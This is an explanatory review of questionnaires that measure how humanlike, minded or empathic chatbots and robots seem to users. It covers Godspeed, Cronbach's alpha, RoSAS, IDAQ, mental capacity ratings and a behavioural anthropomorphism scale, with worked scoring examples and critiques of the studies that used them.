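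A questionnaire about anthropomorphism records how far someone agrees that a system thinks, understands or has intentions, but these items have no agreed correct answers. Two users may both give "it thinks" the top rating, one because the system solves problems in steps and the other because they believe it worries about them, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish them. Whether AI systems are conscious or have feelings is disputed, so a researcher who scores a high rating on those items as an error has assumed the answer. To count mistakes, researchers need questions with answers they can check, such as whether deleting a reasoning step would change the result, who wrote the text in the reasoning panel, or whether the system's answer is correct.

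## Godspeed and other ratings of how humanlike a system seems

Researchers often measure how humanlike a chatbot seems to its users with Godspeed, a questionnaire from robotics. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) introduced it in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots*. They wrote it for engineers, who tended to make up their own questions without testing them. Bartneck and colleagues argued that an untested questionnaire deserves no more trust than an untested voltmeter, and that nobody could compare results when every team asked different questions. They collected existing measures of the five concepts in the title and rewrote them in one format. They named the set Godspeed because they wanted to help robot makers on their way.

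Godspeed uses semantic differential scales. The respondent sees two opposed words with the numbers 1 to 5 between them and picks the number that fits their impression.

| Scale | Word pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 5 | machinelike / humanlike |
| Animacy | 6 | dead / alive |
| Likeability | 5 | unfriendly / friendly |
| Perceived intelligence | 5 | incompetent / competent |
| Perceived safety | 3 | anxious / relaxed |

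On the first four scales people rate the robot, and on perceived safety they rate their own feelings. Studies of chatbots mostly use the anthropomorphism scale, which consists of these pairs:

- fake / natural
- machinelike / humanlike
- unconscious / conscious
- artificial / lifelike
- moving rigidly / moving elegantly

### Scoring one respondent

Suppose Dana has just read a chatbot's thinking panel and its answer. She gives it 4 for natural, because the sentences read easily, and 3 for humanlike. She gives it 2 for conscious, because she doubts that it is but isn't sure, and 4 for lifelike. The next pair is about movement, but text doesn't move, so she might pick 1 because she saw nothing elegant, or 3 because the question makes no sense to her.

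Researchers who study chatbots often spare her the problem by putting a different pair in its place. Others use a shorter scale: Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a version with four questions instead of five. A respondent's score is the plain average of the answers, so if Dana rates only the first four pairs, hers is

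(4 + 3 + 2 + 4) / 4 = 3.25

If she had to rate the movement and picked 1, her score would be 14 / 5 = 2.8, although her opinion of the chatbot would be the same.

Dana's average also doesn't show her individual answers. Someone who answered 2, 3, 5 and 3 would score 3.25 too. They would have found the text rather fake and been sure that the chatbot was conscious, which is nearly the reverse of what Dana thinks.

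Researchers have to reverse the third word pair in the perceived safety scale, quiescent / surprised, before averaging, because its calm word is at the low end while the other two pairs have theirs at the high end. In Bartneck and colleagues' data, the third pair correlated at about −0.7 with each of the others. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports reversing the pair, then leaving the whole scale out of the analysis because being relaxed, calm and unsurprised seemed a poor match for feeling safe.

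### What Cronbach's alpha measures

A scale with several items makes sense only if the items have something in common. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of internal consistency. For a scale with k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Here are Dana and three other invented people, with the variance of each column in the last row:

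| | Natural | Humanlike | Conscious | Lifelike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Dana | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Emil | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| Variance | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 15.33 |

The four item variances add up to 5.33, so

α = 4/3 × (1 − 5.33 / 15.33) = 0.87

If the answers to different items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. Here the totals vary much more than that, because someone who gives a high number on one item tends to give high numbers on the others, so the differences between people add up across items. If each person gave the same answer to every item, alpha would be 1.

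Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the items in a scale, and researchers usually look for a value of at least 0.7. For the Godspeed questionnaire, Bartneck and colleagues report 0.86 to 0.93 for anthropomorphism, from studies in which people rated a human, an android and a masked android. They report 0.70 for animacy.

Alpha does not depend on how high the answers are. The four invented people mostly deny that the chatbot is conscious, with an average of 1.5. Adding three points to each of their answers on that item raises its average to 4.5, so they all now affirm that the chatbot is conscious. The group's mean score rises from 3.0 to 3.75, but alpha stays at 0.87 because adding a constant does not change any variance.

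*Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) shows how a total score can hide differences between groups of statements by averaging them together. Nine of the researchers' colleagues, who had used a companion chatbot for a month, rated seven statements drawn from its description of itself. They agreed 72% of the time with the four statements about its tastes and style, such as being sensitive to sound, but only 22% of the time with the three about other people, such as being changed by its conversations. Alpha was also low, at 0.52, but as Ikeda and Ishikawa note, that is a separate finding, and a high alpha would not have ruled out this difference.

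Alpha also rises with the number of items. Tarlan and Erdal (2024), in *How Can I Assist You Today?*, had ten students talk to a small humanoid robot called Nao and to an animated man on a screen, both of which used a GPT-3 model to write their replies. Alpha for animacy was 0.30 for the robot and 0.38 for the avatar, which is very poor, and for anthropomorphism it was 0.61 and 0.70. They then pooled all 20 items from four Godspeed scales, got 0.84 and 0.83, and concluded that the consistency was sufficient. With 20 items of similar variance, however, an average correlation of only about 0.21 between items is enough to produce 0.84. Five items with the same average correlation would give 0.57. (Ten people are also too few to estimate alpha with any precision.)

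The robot study that left out perceived safety shows the same thing on a larger scale. Alpha ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 for its separate Godspeed scales and was 0.96 for a satisfaction questionnaire. It was highest, at 0.97, when all the items were combined, even though being pleased with a robot and finding it lifelike are presumably different things.

### From consistency to validity

Researchers use factor analysis to find out whether a questionnaire measures one thing or several. They use the correlations between all the items to find groups whose ratings rise and fall together. The analysis describes each group by an unobserved "factor" and gives every item a loading, a number for how closely the item follows that factor. If "natural", "humanlike" and "lifelike" had high loadings on one factor and "conscious" on another, averaging all four ratings would mix two different impressions. Researchers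 name the factors themselves, so even a clean result shows only that answers to certain items go together, not what those items measure.

A scale has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named after. Its scores should agree with other measures of the same thing, differ from measures of other things, and change when the thing itself changes. Bartneck and colleagues wrote that establishing this would take years of experience with the Godspeed questionnaire. They claimed only content validity, arguing that experts had conducted the studies the items came from.

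HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), part of a collection of robotics questionnaires at George Mason University, lists no factor analysis or test of validity in the original paper and rates Godspeed 23% on a 13-item checklist. This rating is a bit too harsh. The page ticks four checklist items, which make 31%, and it marks the origin of the questionnaire's items as undiscussed although the paper names the earlier questionnaire behind each scale. The original paper does lack those tests, however, so Ibrahim and colleagues are generous when they call the anthropomorphism scale "validated". Bartneck reviewed his own instrument in 2023 and, by Tarlan and Erdal's account, found reliability and validity consistently good for everything except perceived safety.

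A questionnaire can produce consistent scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. In an extreme example, *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (June 2026) had two language models fill in the questionnaires themselves. On the anthropomorphism scale, it reports a consistency within each model of 0.98 for Claude Sonnet and 0.93 for GPT-4o, and a correlation of 0.84 between the two. Few groups of people would agree this closely, but these figures don't show that the robots seemed humanlike to a person.

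### Overlapping scales, mixed items and doubtful opposites

Ho and MacDorman (2010) tested Godspeed on humanlike characters in *Revisiting the uncanny valley theory*. The scores for anthropomorphism, animacy and likeability correlated at 0.67 to 0.89. At the highest correlation, one score accounts for almost 80% of the variation in the other. Ho and MacDorman suspected that the three scales do not measure distinct concepts, and that people give good marks to characters they find humanlike.

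Bartneck and colleagues had expected some of this. The pair artificial / lifelike appears in both the anthropomorphism and the animacy scale, and they defended the repetition by arguing that being alive is an essential part of being humanlike. They advised anyone who uses both scales to check the correlation. Two measures can correlate and still be different, as height and weight do. A better test is whether one score can change while the other stays about the same. Tarlan and Erdal's students liked the robot a good deal more than the avatar (4.74 against 3.88) but rated the two about the same on anthropomorphism (3.22 against 3.02). The study had only ten participants, so this is at most a hint that likeability, at least, is separable from anthropomorphism.

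The mixture inside the anthropomorphism scale seems a more serious problem for anyone interested in minds. "Moving elegantly" is about a body, "natural" could be about a style of writing, and "conscious" is about a mind. The same ten students gave the robot an average of 3.7 for conscious and 2.6 for humanlike. The overall score of 3.22 falls between the two and describes neither. (The answers may not have been entirely spontaneous either. The prompt told the model that it wanted people to see it as "natural, humanlike, conscious, lifelike, and elegant", which is practically the questionnaire.)

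Verhagen and colleagues (2015) also write in *Better Use of Semantic Differential* that each pair of words in a semantic differential should be antonyms, and several Godspeed pairs are doubtful by this standard. Godspeed pairs "fake" with "natural", but the opposite of "fake" is "genuine", and a chatbot's prose can be natural while being entirely artificial. Someone might reasonably find a reasoning model both very machinelike and very humanlike if its reasoning panel mixes "hmm" with algebra. They could only pick 3, the same number as someone who finds it neither.

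Bartneck and colleagues defend the format by citing a study by Powers and Kiesler, the source of their anthropomorphism items, in which separate ratings of human-likeness and machine-likeness had a correlation of −0.23. They treat the negative correlation as support, but ratings of true opposites should correlate at close to −1. At −0.23, one rating accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Careless answers and a habit of agreeing with everything would weaken the correlation, but hardly by that much, so the figure looks more like evidence for the critics.

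The best defense of Godspeed is that Bartneck and colleagues meant its scores to help engineers compare two versions of a robot, not to serve as absolute values. An imperfect pair of words is less of a problem in such a comparison because it is equally imperfect for both versions.

### Two replacements and what they leave out

In *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect*, Ho and MacDorman (2017) revised their 2010 alternative to Godspeed. The uncanny valley is the idea that characters become unpleasant when they look almost but not quite human. To plot that effect, Ho and MacDorman needed a measure of humanness that did not also measure liking. Thirty people sorted 12 characters from video clips (five robots, five computer animations and two humans) into their own categories, then said which adjectives mattered for each category. A pair of opposite adjectives was unbalanced if, for example, "mortal"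 mattered much more or less for robots than its opposite did. Finally, 1,311 students rated the clips.

The revised humanness index has five pairs: inanimate / living, synthetic / real, mechanical movement / biological movement, human-made / humanlike, and without definite lifespan / mortal. The five pairs had an alpha of 0.84 and loaded on one factor. Attractiveness and eeriness have separate indices, and eeriness was almost uncorrelated with humanness (0.04), as intended. According to HRI Scale Database's *Uncanny Valley Effect* (2025), the complete set has 18 pairs, rated from −3 to +3.

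Ho and MacDorman's index still had pairs that were not true opposites, such as "human-made" and "humanlike", which both describe every android. Four of the five humanness pairs had been significantly unbalanced for at least one category of character, but Ho and MacDorman kept them because they were statistically consistent with each other. The index is an odd fit for chatbots because it includes a pair on movement and one on lifespan, and it dropped "conscious", the only Godspeed pair that was clearly about a mind.

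The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), by Colleen Carpinella and colleagues, does away with pairs. People see single words and rate how closely they associate each one with robots. HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) lists all 18:

| Dimension | Words |
|---|---|
| Competence | capable, responsive, interactive, reliable, competent, knowledgeable |
| Warmth | happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate, emotional |
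| Discomfort | scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful, aggressive |

Each word is rated separately, so a person can call a system both reliable and strange. Carpinella and colleagues used factor analysis and tested the scale's validity, and it scores 85% on the checklist where Godspeed did poorly. Pan, Croft and Niemeyer (2017), in *Validation of the Robot Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) for Human-Robot Interaction*, later tested the scale with people who handed objects to a robot, and again found that each dimension was consistent and measured one thing.

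RoSAS has no items for how natural, humanlike or conscious a system seems. "Feeling" and "emotional" come closest to describing a mind, but they are averaged with "happy" and "social" into the warmth score, so a chatbot could score high because it seems cheerful and good company. The competence score doesn't help much in measuring humanlikeness either, because people can call a search engine reliable and knowledgeable.

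Newer scales fill some of the gaps. Yu and Lan (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Anthropomorphism in Role-Playing AI Chatbots on Media Dependency*, asked 149 users of a Chinese role-playing app to rate chatbots on a 16-item scale by Nicolas Spatola and colleagues. The scale's agency dimension uses the words rational, self-reliant, intelligent and intentional, which are fairly close to what people might mean by thinking. But its sociability dimension includes "trustworthy", so a researcher who used the total anthropomorphism score to predict trust would partly be predicting trust from itself. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023) describes an 18-item scale for machines that people talk to. One of its factors is human-likeness, but only in how the system communicates.

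### Rewriting the items for chatbots

Most chatbot studies use an edited version of Godspeed. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 to read two conversations about a school project. In one, the chatbot told the student "I care", and in the other it said that AI doesn't experience feelings. The children rated each chatbot on five pairs of opposing descriptions. Three pairs were close to the originals, a fourth changed "conscious" to "aware", and the fifth replaced the pair about movement with "communicates poorly / communicates clearly". The caring chatbot averaged 4.03 (alpha 0.92) and the other averaged 3.30 (alpha 0.91).

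In *Why should I use social chatbots?*, Rüth, Eifler and Schneider (2026) asked 180 adults in Germany to rate chatbots on four pairs of opposite descriptions, each with a seven-point scale. They kept machinelike / humanlike and artificial / lifelike from Godspeed, and added "communicates unnaturally / communicates naturally" and "has no will of its own / has a will of its own". Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.77 for one sample conversation and at least 0.88 for the ten shorter ones that followed.

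Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Delivered Conversation Versus AI Chatbot Conversation in Increasing Heart Attack Knowledge*, replaced the movement pair with "adaptive / rigid" for women who had texted with either a nurse or a chatbot. They also reversed the seven-point scale, so that 1 meant natural and 7 meant fake. A high score on their Anthropomorphism Scale therefore means that the messages seemed mechanical.

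These edits are all reasonable, and the alphas are fine wherever the teams report them. But suppose Dana fills in the adolescent version. As before, she gives 4 for realistic, 3 for human-like, 4 for life-like and 2 for aware. She then gives 5 for "communicates clearly", because the answer was very clear. Her score is 18 / 5 = 3.6, compared with 2.8 on the original five items and 3.25 on four, though none of her opinions have changed.

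A chatbot that scores 3.6 in one study did not necessarily seem more human than one that scores 2.8 in another. A researcher can convert a seven-point scale to five points and flip a reversed scale, but no calculation can correct for different items. It is easier to agree that a chatbot communicates clearly than that it has a will of its own. Scores can also differ because the items were translated or because people rated different things. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) describes using the items for a model's responses, and it is hard to know what a participant would mean by calling a response conscious. The same study used a separate questionnaire, IDAQ, to measure people's general tendency to anthropomorphise. Even with identical items, Bartneck and colleagues expected that repeating the same experiment after twenty years would give different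 results, because people get used to robots.

Comparisons within a study are much safer. The same children rated both chatbots on the same pairs, so the gap between 4.03 and 3.30 shows that the caring one made a more humanlike impression. The averages don't show whether one item, such as "aware" or "human-like", produced the gap or all five contributed about equally. The mean of each item would show this, but the high alphas don't, because they describe differences between children, not between chatbots.

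### A user who believes that the model thinks

None of the original anthropomorphism pairs is about thinking, planning or understanding, so a user who believes that a model thinks can score much lower than one who doesn't. For example, one user might believe that a reasoning model really works through a problem, but in a way quite unlike a person and without any experience. She could answer 3 for natural and 1 for humanlike, conscious and lifelike, which averages 1.5. Another user might enjoy a chatbot's company and find its messages warm and lively, but be convinced that it only predicts the next word. He could answer 5 for natural, 5 for humanlike, 1 for conscious and 4 for lifelike, which averages 3.75.

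A system can score high just because of how it writes. In part of their study, Ibrahim and colleagues had one language model play a human user and talk to four chatbots, then asked crowd workers to rate both sides of 290 conversations on the four-question version of the anthropomorphism scale. The simulated user averaged 4.46 and the chatbots 3.47. Both sides were language models, so the difference came from the roles they played and how they wrote. The ratings may reflect which side the raters took for a person, which is useful for testing a simulation but is not a judgment about which model thinks.

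Researchers can still use Godspeed to test whether a thinking panel makes a chatbot seem more humanlike, if they randomly assign who sees the panel and give everyone the same items. If the average rises, the ratings for "conscious" are worth examining separately, since only that item is directly about having a mind. Even so, a rating of 4 could be a considered opinion or a way of saying that the text was lively, and being conscious is different from working through a problem. Mental capacity ratings, in which people judge abilities such as planning, knowing or suffering one at a time, come closer to measuring what people believe about the chatbot's mind.

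## Questionnaires on minds, dispositions and behaviour towards chatbots

Two people can read the same thinking panel and rate the chatbot very differently because one of them tends to see minds in many things, including cars and thunderstorms. Researchers need to measure that tendency separately to find out how much of a rating comes from the person and how much from the chatbot.

Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010), in *Who Sees Human?*, provided one three years after publishing their theory of why people anthropomorphise. Their Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) has 15 questions of the form "To what extent does a tree have a mind of its own?" Each question combines one of five mental traits with an animal, a part of nature or a piece of technology. HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) lists them all:

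| To what extent does it have... | Animals | Nature | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| a mind of its own | insect | tree | computer |
| free will | fish | mountain | car |
| intentions | cow | wind | technology in general |
| consciousness | reptile | ocean | robot |
| emotions | cheetah | the environment | television set |

People answer on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much), and researchers add up the answers for a total between 0 and 150. The full questionnaire also has 15 questions that have nothing to do with minds, such as how lethargic the average camera is. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory-of-mind in brain and behaviour* describes these as a control. Someone who gives the camera a 9 may tend to give high ratings whatever the question.

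The total score can be misleading in research on machines. A vet who gives every animal an 8 and everything else a 0 scores 40, as does someone who gives every animal a 2 and everything else a 3, but only the second person rates machines above 0. The vet may also be right, since many biologists would agree that cheetahs have emotions. HRI Scale Database records two dimensions, animals and non-animals, and a researcher who studies chatbots would do better to report them separately.

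### What a general tendency predicts

Waytz and colleagues found that IDAQ scores predicted how much moral concern people had for an agent, how much trust and responsibility they gave it, and how much it influenced them socially. The questionnaire is reasonably consistent, with an alpha of 0.80 in the brain-imaging study with the lethargic camera and 0.87 in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*. It meets nine of the 13 items on the HRI Scale Database checklist, and most of those it misses concern reporting, such as listing all the candidate questions.

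Later studies found weaker links with reactions to particular objects. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a study of robot pets, people with higher IDAQ scores found the robots more alive and were more open to having one as a companion, but the scores explained only about 6% and 4% of the variation in these ratings, respectively. In *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades*, 305 people from Germany, Canada and Denmark filled in a nine-question version, and their scores did not predict how much they anthropomorphised house fronts.

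One possible reason is that the IDAQ's questions are so abstract. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* contrasts the IDAQ with the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which has statements about everyday life such as "On occasions I feel that my computer/printer/smartphone is being deliberately awkward". Someone could agree with that statement and still give machines a 0 for free will. *Imagining Others' Minds* makes a similar distinction between perceiving an object in mental terms and explicitly ascribing mental states to it; the IDAQ measures the latter.

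### Why the IDAQ is a baseline

An experimenter who used the IDAQ as the outcome could miss a real change in how people saw the chatbot. Ten minutes with a thinking panel should not change how participants rate fish or mountains, so only their answers to the five technology questions have much chance of changing. A participant who raised the computer's rating by two points would add two points to a total out of 150.

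The questionnaire is more useful before an experiment. Researchers can use it to check that their groups are alike, as *(Hu)man-Like Robots* did with a five-question version for a German and an English-speaking sample. They can also test whether a display affects only people already disposed to see minds in things, or adjust the ratings for that disposition. Adjusting gives a modest gain in precision. If disposition accounts for 6% of the variation, as it did for the robot pets, the gain is about the same as from recruiting 7% more people.

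Someone who has just had a moving conversation with a chatbot may think of it when answering a question about computers, so it matters whether people fill in the questionnaire before or after the conversation. In *Connect With Me*, participants filled in the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire before starting two weeks with the companion chatbot Replika, then rated Replika on the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale each week.

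The IDAQ's technology questions date from 2010, before modern chatbots, and cover cars, television sets, robots and computers. When people now rate "the average computer", some may think of a laptop and others of a chatbot, and their answers don't show which. The questions also leave out thinking, planning and understanding, so someone could give every machine a 0 and still believe that a reasoning model works through problems. A researcher could add a question about chatbots, but in an experiment about a chatbot, that question would measure the outcome and so should not be part of the baseline.

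### Ten answers instead of one

Chelse Swoopes, Tyler Holloway and Elena Glassman used the IDAQ and Godspeed together in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*. A language model generates text partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A chat window usually shows only one answer, as a person would. The researchers suspected that this encourages users to anthropomorphise the model, and that seeing ten answers at once would make them see it more as a machine.

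Nineteen people from the researchers' university, most of them PhD students, first filled in the IDAQ. Each then got one of four questions, such as who invented the lightbulb or how a senior engineer can keep a healthy work-life balance. They saw GPT-4's responses in three formats: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour. After each format, they rated the responses on four Godspeed pairs and answered questions about trust and workload. Half started with the single answer and half with the sets of ten.

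The number of answers had no significant effect on any questionnaire, but participants' comments suggest that it affected people in opposite ways. Two participants had the same logic puzzle, for which GPT-4 often contradicted itself. One called the output "word salad", while the other rated it "Very lifelike, so a five, with all these different responses". Another, who had the question about work-life balance, pointed out that a person asked ten times would also vary their answer. If the display lowered some people's ratings and raised others', the average could stay the same even if nearly everyone reacted. A plot of each person's change would show whether this happened.

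The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. With 19 people, a comparison between two displays has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the within-person changes.

IDAQ scores were low on average, and Swoopes and colleagues suggest that this left little anthropomorphism for the ten answers to reduce. That is possible, but someone who denies that machines have free will can still find GPT-4's prose very natural. The Godspeed ratings of the single answer are more direct evidence, because they measure how humanlike the responses seemed to begin with.

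Everyone in this experiment rated all three displays, so stable differences in disposition largely cancel out when each person's ratings are compared. The researchers could still have used the IDAQ to test whether people with high scores reacted differently from people with low ones. They did not, and the comparison would have made little sense with 19 people, but they recommend it for a larger study.

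The version of the IDAQ in the paper's appendix mistakenly repeats the question about robots' consciousness and omits the one about technology's intentions. If participants saw that version, their total scores are not quite comparable with those from other studies.

### Planning without feeling

Mental capacity ratings describe a person's view of one system in more detail. They go back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which examined whether people see minds as differing along only one dimension. Respondents read short descriptions, with photos, of 13 characters, including ordinary adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a robot called Kismet. They then compared the characters in pairs on one of 18 capacities, for example by saying which was more able to feel pain. There were 2,399 respondents, according to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind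 perception*.

Gray and colleagues found that the characters differed along two dimensions:

- Experience covered 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, desire, pride, joy and consciousness.
- Agency covered the other seven: self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought.

Respondents saw ordinary adults as having a lot of both agency and experience. They saw God as having much agency but little experience, and the man in a vegetative state as having some experience but very little agency. They saw the robot Kismet as having some agency and hardly any experience.

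In four studies, reported in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) found three groups of capacities, which they named body, heart and mind. Roughly, these cover physical sensations such as hunger, social emotions such as pride, and perceiving and reasoning. Each group contains some experience and some agency. Weisman and colleagues call the earlier conclusion that these are the two core components of minds "premature". They suggest that the two-part framework may describe how people see the differences between characters rather than how they think a single mind fits together.

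That objection matters for chatbots because users usually rate one system on many capacities, whereas respondents in 2007 compared characters on one capacity at a time. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), for instance, users rated what their AI companion could do on a seven-point scale from "not capable at all" to "fully capable". The two dimensions may not appear in ratings like these, so researchers have to check for them again.

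However many dimensions there are, a single average can conceal them. Suppose three users rate a chatbot on six capacities from 1 to 7:

| | Plan | Think | Remember | Feel pain | Feel fear | Feel joy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Omar | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Lena | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 |

Nora uses a reasoning model for work and believes that it plans and thinks but feels nothing. Lena talks to a companion app in the evenings and believes that it has feelings but no real plans. Omar is unsure about every capacity on the list. All three have the same overall average, although Nora and Lena disagree about every capacity. Averaging agency and experience separately shows this difference. Nora scores 6.0 for agency and 1.0 for experience, while Lena scores 1.3 and 5.7.

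The same problem affects experiments. A panel of reasoning steps might raise each of the first three ratings by one point, and a panel of sympathetic text might do the same for the last three. Both would raise the overall average by 0.5, so a researcher who reported only the average would conclude that the panels had the same effect.

### Short scales for a chatbot's mind

Many chatbot studies use a much shorter questionnaire. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 244 people label images with a chatbot that made mistakes, apologised, and blamed the mistakes on dust, heat and long working hours. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far the chatbot had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness, desires, beliefs and the ability to experience emotions.

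The average was 3.42, slightly below the midpoint of 4, and alpha was 0.93. Scores also varied with the chatbot's behaviour, averaging 4.14 when it expressed emotions such as sadness and self-blame and 2.70 when it only stated facts, a difference of more than one standard deviation. But as with the panels that promised empathy, some participants may have been repeating what they had read, since the chatbot had called its conditions "so frustrating".

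Nora would get a low score on this scale because it has no questions about planning, thinking or remembering. If she gave 4 for intentions, 5 for beliefs and 1 for every other item, her average would be 2.0. A researcher might then classify her as seeing little mind in the chatbot, although she thinks it reasons well.

The phrase "a mind of its own" is also hard to interpret, because people can think of a clock or a car this way while knowing that it may lack what real mental states require (Theriault and Young, 2014). High ratings for this item may also partly reflect unpredictability. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) gives the example of a car that seems to have a mind of its own when it lurches forward during braking. The chatbot in the image task labelled the first 12 images correctly and the last eight wrongly. Everyone saw these mistakes, so they don't explain the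 differences between the groups, but they may have raised the ratings overall.

Some questions combine two capacities. The candidate questions in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) include "The chatbot gives me the impression that it has intentions or feelings". A user who gets the impression of intentions but not feelings can't show this with a single answer. The researchers also merged questions on anthropomorphism and empathy into one factor called "humanlikeness", whose candidate questions range from whether the chatbot seems friendly to whether it understands what the user is thinking.

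Studies also define "agency" differently. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, conclude from earlier research that people generally grant language models moderate agency and minimal experience. For their own survey of 758 people, they left experience out and defined agency as acting autonomously, intentionally and under one's own direction. People who found a model more intelligent did not see it as significantly more agentic in this sense. This makes sense for a definition centred on independence, because a user can find a reasoning model brilliant and still think that it only does what people tell it to do. It would be more surprising under Gray and colleagues' definition, which includes thought and memory.

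### What people do with chatbots

Capacity ratings record what people say about a chatbot's mind. Ibrahim, Telle and colleagues (2026), in *Gender similarity effects in human-AI interaction*, asked people about their own behaviour instead. Their Behavioral AI Anthropomorphism Scale (BAAS) covers reciprocity and "socioemotional alignment" with chatbots. Returning a chatbot's courtesy would be an example of reciprocity, and matching its emotional tone would be an example of alignment.

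The researchers collected answers from 933 people and split the sample at random, which lets researchers look for a structure in one part and test it on the other. They found two factors, which also fit together under one overall score. Alpha was between 0.83 and 0.91. The structure fits the data acceptably, though not as well as the word "robust" in the abstract suggests. By common rules of thumb, two of the four published fit measures are good (CFI = 0.966 and SRMR = 0.044), TLI (0.949) just misses the usual threshold of 0.95, and RMSEA (0.079) is just under the lenient limit of 0.08.

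A new scale is useful only if it measures something that existing scales don't. Ibrahim, Telle and colleagues compared theirs with a measure of psychological anthropomorphism, meaning what people attribute to a chatbot or perceive in it. They used a ratio called HTMT:

HTMT = (average correlation between items from different scales) / √(average correlation within scale A × average correlation within scale B)

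A value near 1 means that items from different scales correlate as strongly as items from the same scale, so the scales are practically indistinguishable. Researchers usually want a value below 0.85, or below 0.90 if they are lenient. The result was 0.85, right at the stricter limit. In this sample, what people say they do with chatbots is therefore closely related to what they attribute to them, and the evidence that these are separate concepts is weak.

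Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. When the researchers added the behaviour scores to an analysis that already included psychological anthropomorphism, the scores accounted for another 6 to 7% of the variation in trust. The abstract describes behaviour as "a central mechanism shaping trust", but these associations can't establish that, since people who already trust a chatbot may talk to it more warmly. The scale also relies on self-reports, and few users could say accurately how often they type "please". Chat logs would be better evidence where available.

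### Does politeness show belief?

People in Clifford Nass's experiments were polite to computers but denied that computers deserved it, which suggests they were polite out of habit. UX Magazine's *The 4 Degrees of Anthropomorphism of Generative AI* similarly compares saying "please" and "thank you" to AI to the way people treat a store clerk or taxi driver. But users might also be polite because they believe the chatbot can be hurt, think polite prompts get better answers, or don't want to become rude. All of these users could give the same answer when asked whether they thank chatbots.

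People who reported more social behaviour towards the chatbot also tended to attribute more to it (HTMT = 0.85). This suggests that politeness is not only a habit, since a mere habit should have little to do with what people attribute to a chatbot. The evidence is not conclusive because both measures are questionnaires, and people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on both.

The image-labelling experiment has better evidence because Li and colleagues analysed what people actually wrote. They scored 976 messages from 1 to 9 for how much emotional support each one gave the chatbot. A message that dismissed its troubles scored 1 to 3, and one like "That's okay, don't worry. We all make mistakes" scored 4 to 6. The instructions had made clear to everyone that they were talking to an AI. When the chatbot had a robot's name and picture, used no emojis and expressed little emotion,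 the typical score was about 1.7. With a human name, emojis and emotional language, it was about 4.4. (These figures convert the paper's logarithmic averages back to the original scale.)

Two features can change people's behaviour towards a chatbot about equally but change their beliefs about its mind by different amounts. Emojis and emotional language each raised the typical support score from about 2.2 to 3.0. But emotional language raised the ratings of the chatbot's mind by 1.44 points, and emojis raised them by only 0.45. Emojis also had no significant effect on how much sympathy people said they felt. People may have responded to a friendly, expressive style in kind, as they would in any chat, without believing that the chatbot had much more of a mind.

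Some participants said they had comforted the chatbot out of sympathy for its situation, and others said they did so because it seemed human. Participants gave these reasons afterwards, so those who acted out of habit may have looked for a better reason when asked. The most practical solution is to use the BAAS together with capacity ratings. If Nora reports that she always thanks her chatbot but rates it 1 for every feeling, she probably doesn't thank it because she believes it has feelings.

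The main instruments differ in what people rate, so a researcher has to choose among them according to the question:

| Instrument | What people rate | Items | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godspeed anthropomorphism scale | How humanlike a system seems | 5 word pairs, 1–5 | Short, widely used, available in many languages | Mixes movement, style and consciousness; researchers often change the items |
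| Ho and MacDorman's humanness index | How humanlike a character seems | 5 word pairs, −3 to +3 | Almost unrelated to eeriness | Includes movement and lifespan; nothing clearly about a mind |
| RoSAS | Competence, warmth and discomfort | 18 single words | Well tested; no doubtful opposites | Doesn't measure humanlikeness or thought |
| Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale | How empathic a system seems | 10 statements, 0–100 | Very consistent; stable over twelve weeks | "Trust" is one statement; no item for unwelcome sympathy |
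| IDAQ | Minds of animals, nature and machines in general | 15 questions, 0–10, plus 15 controls | Measures the person separately from the chatbot | Predates modern chatbots; abstract; weak link with reactions to particular objects |
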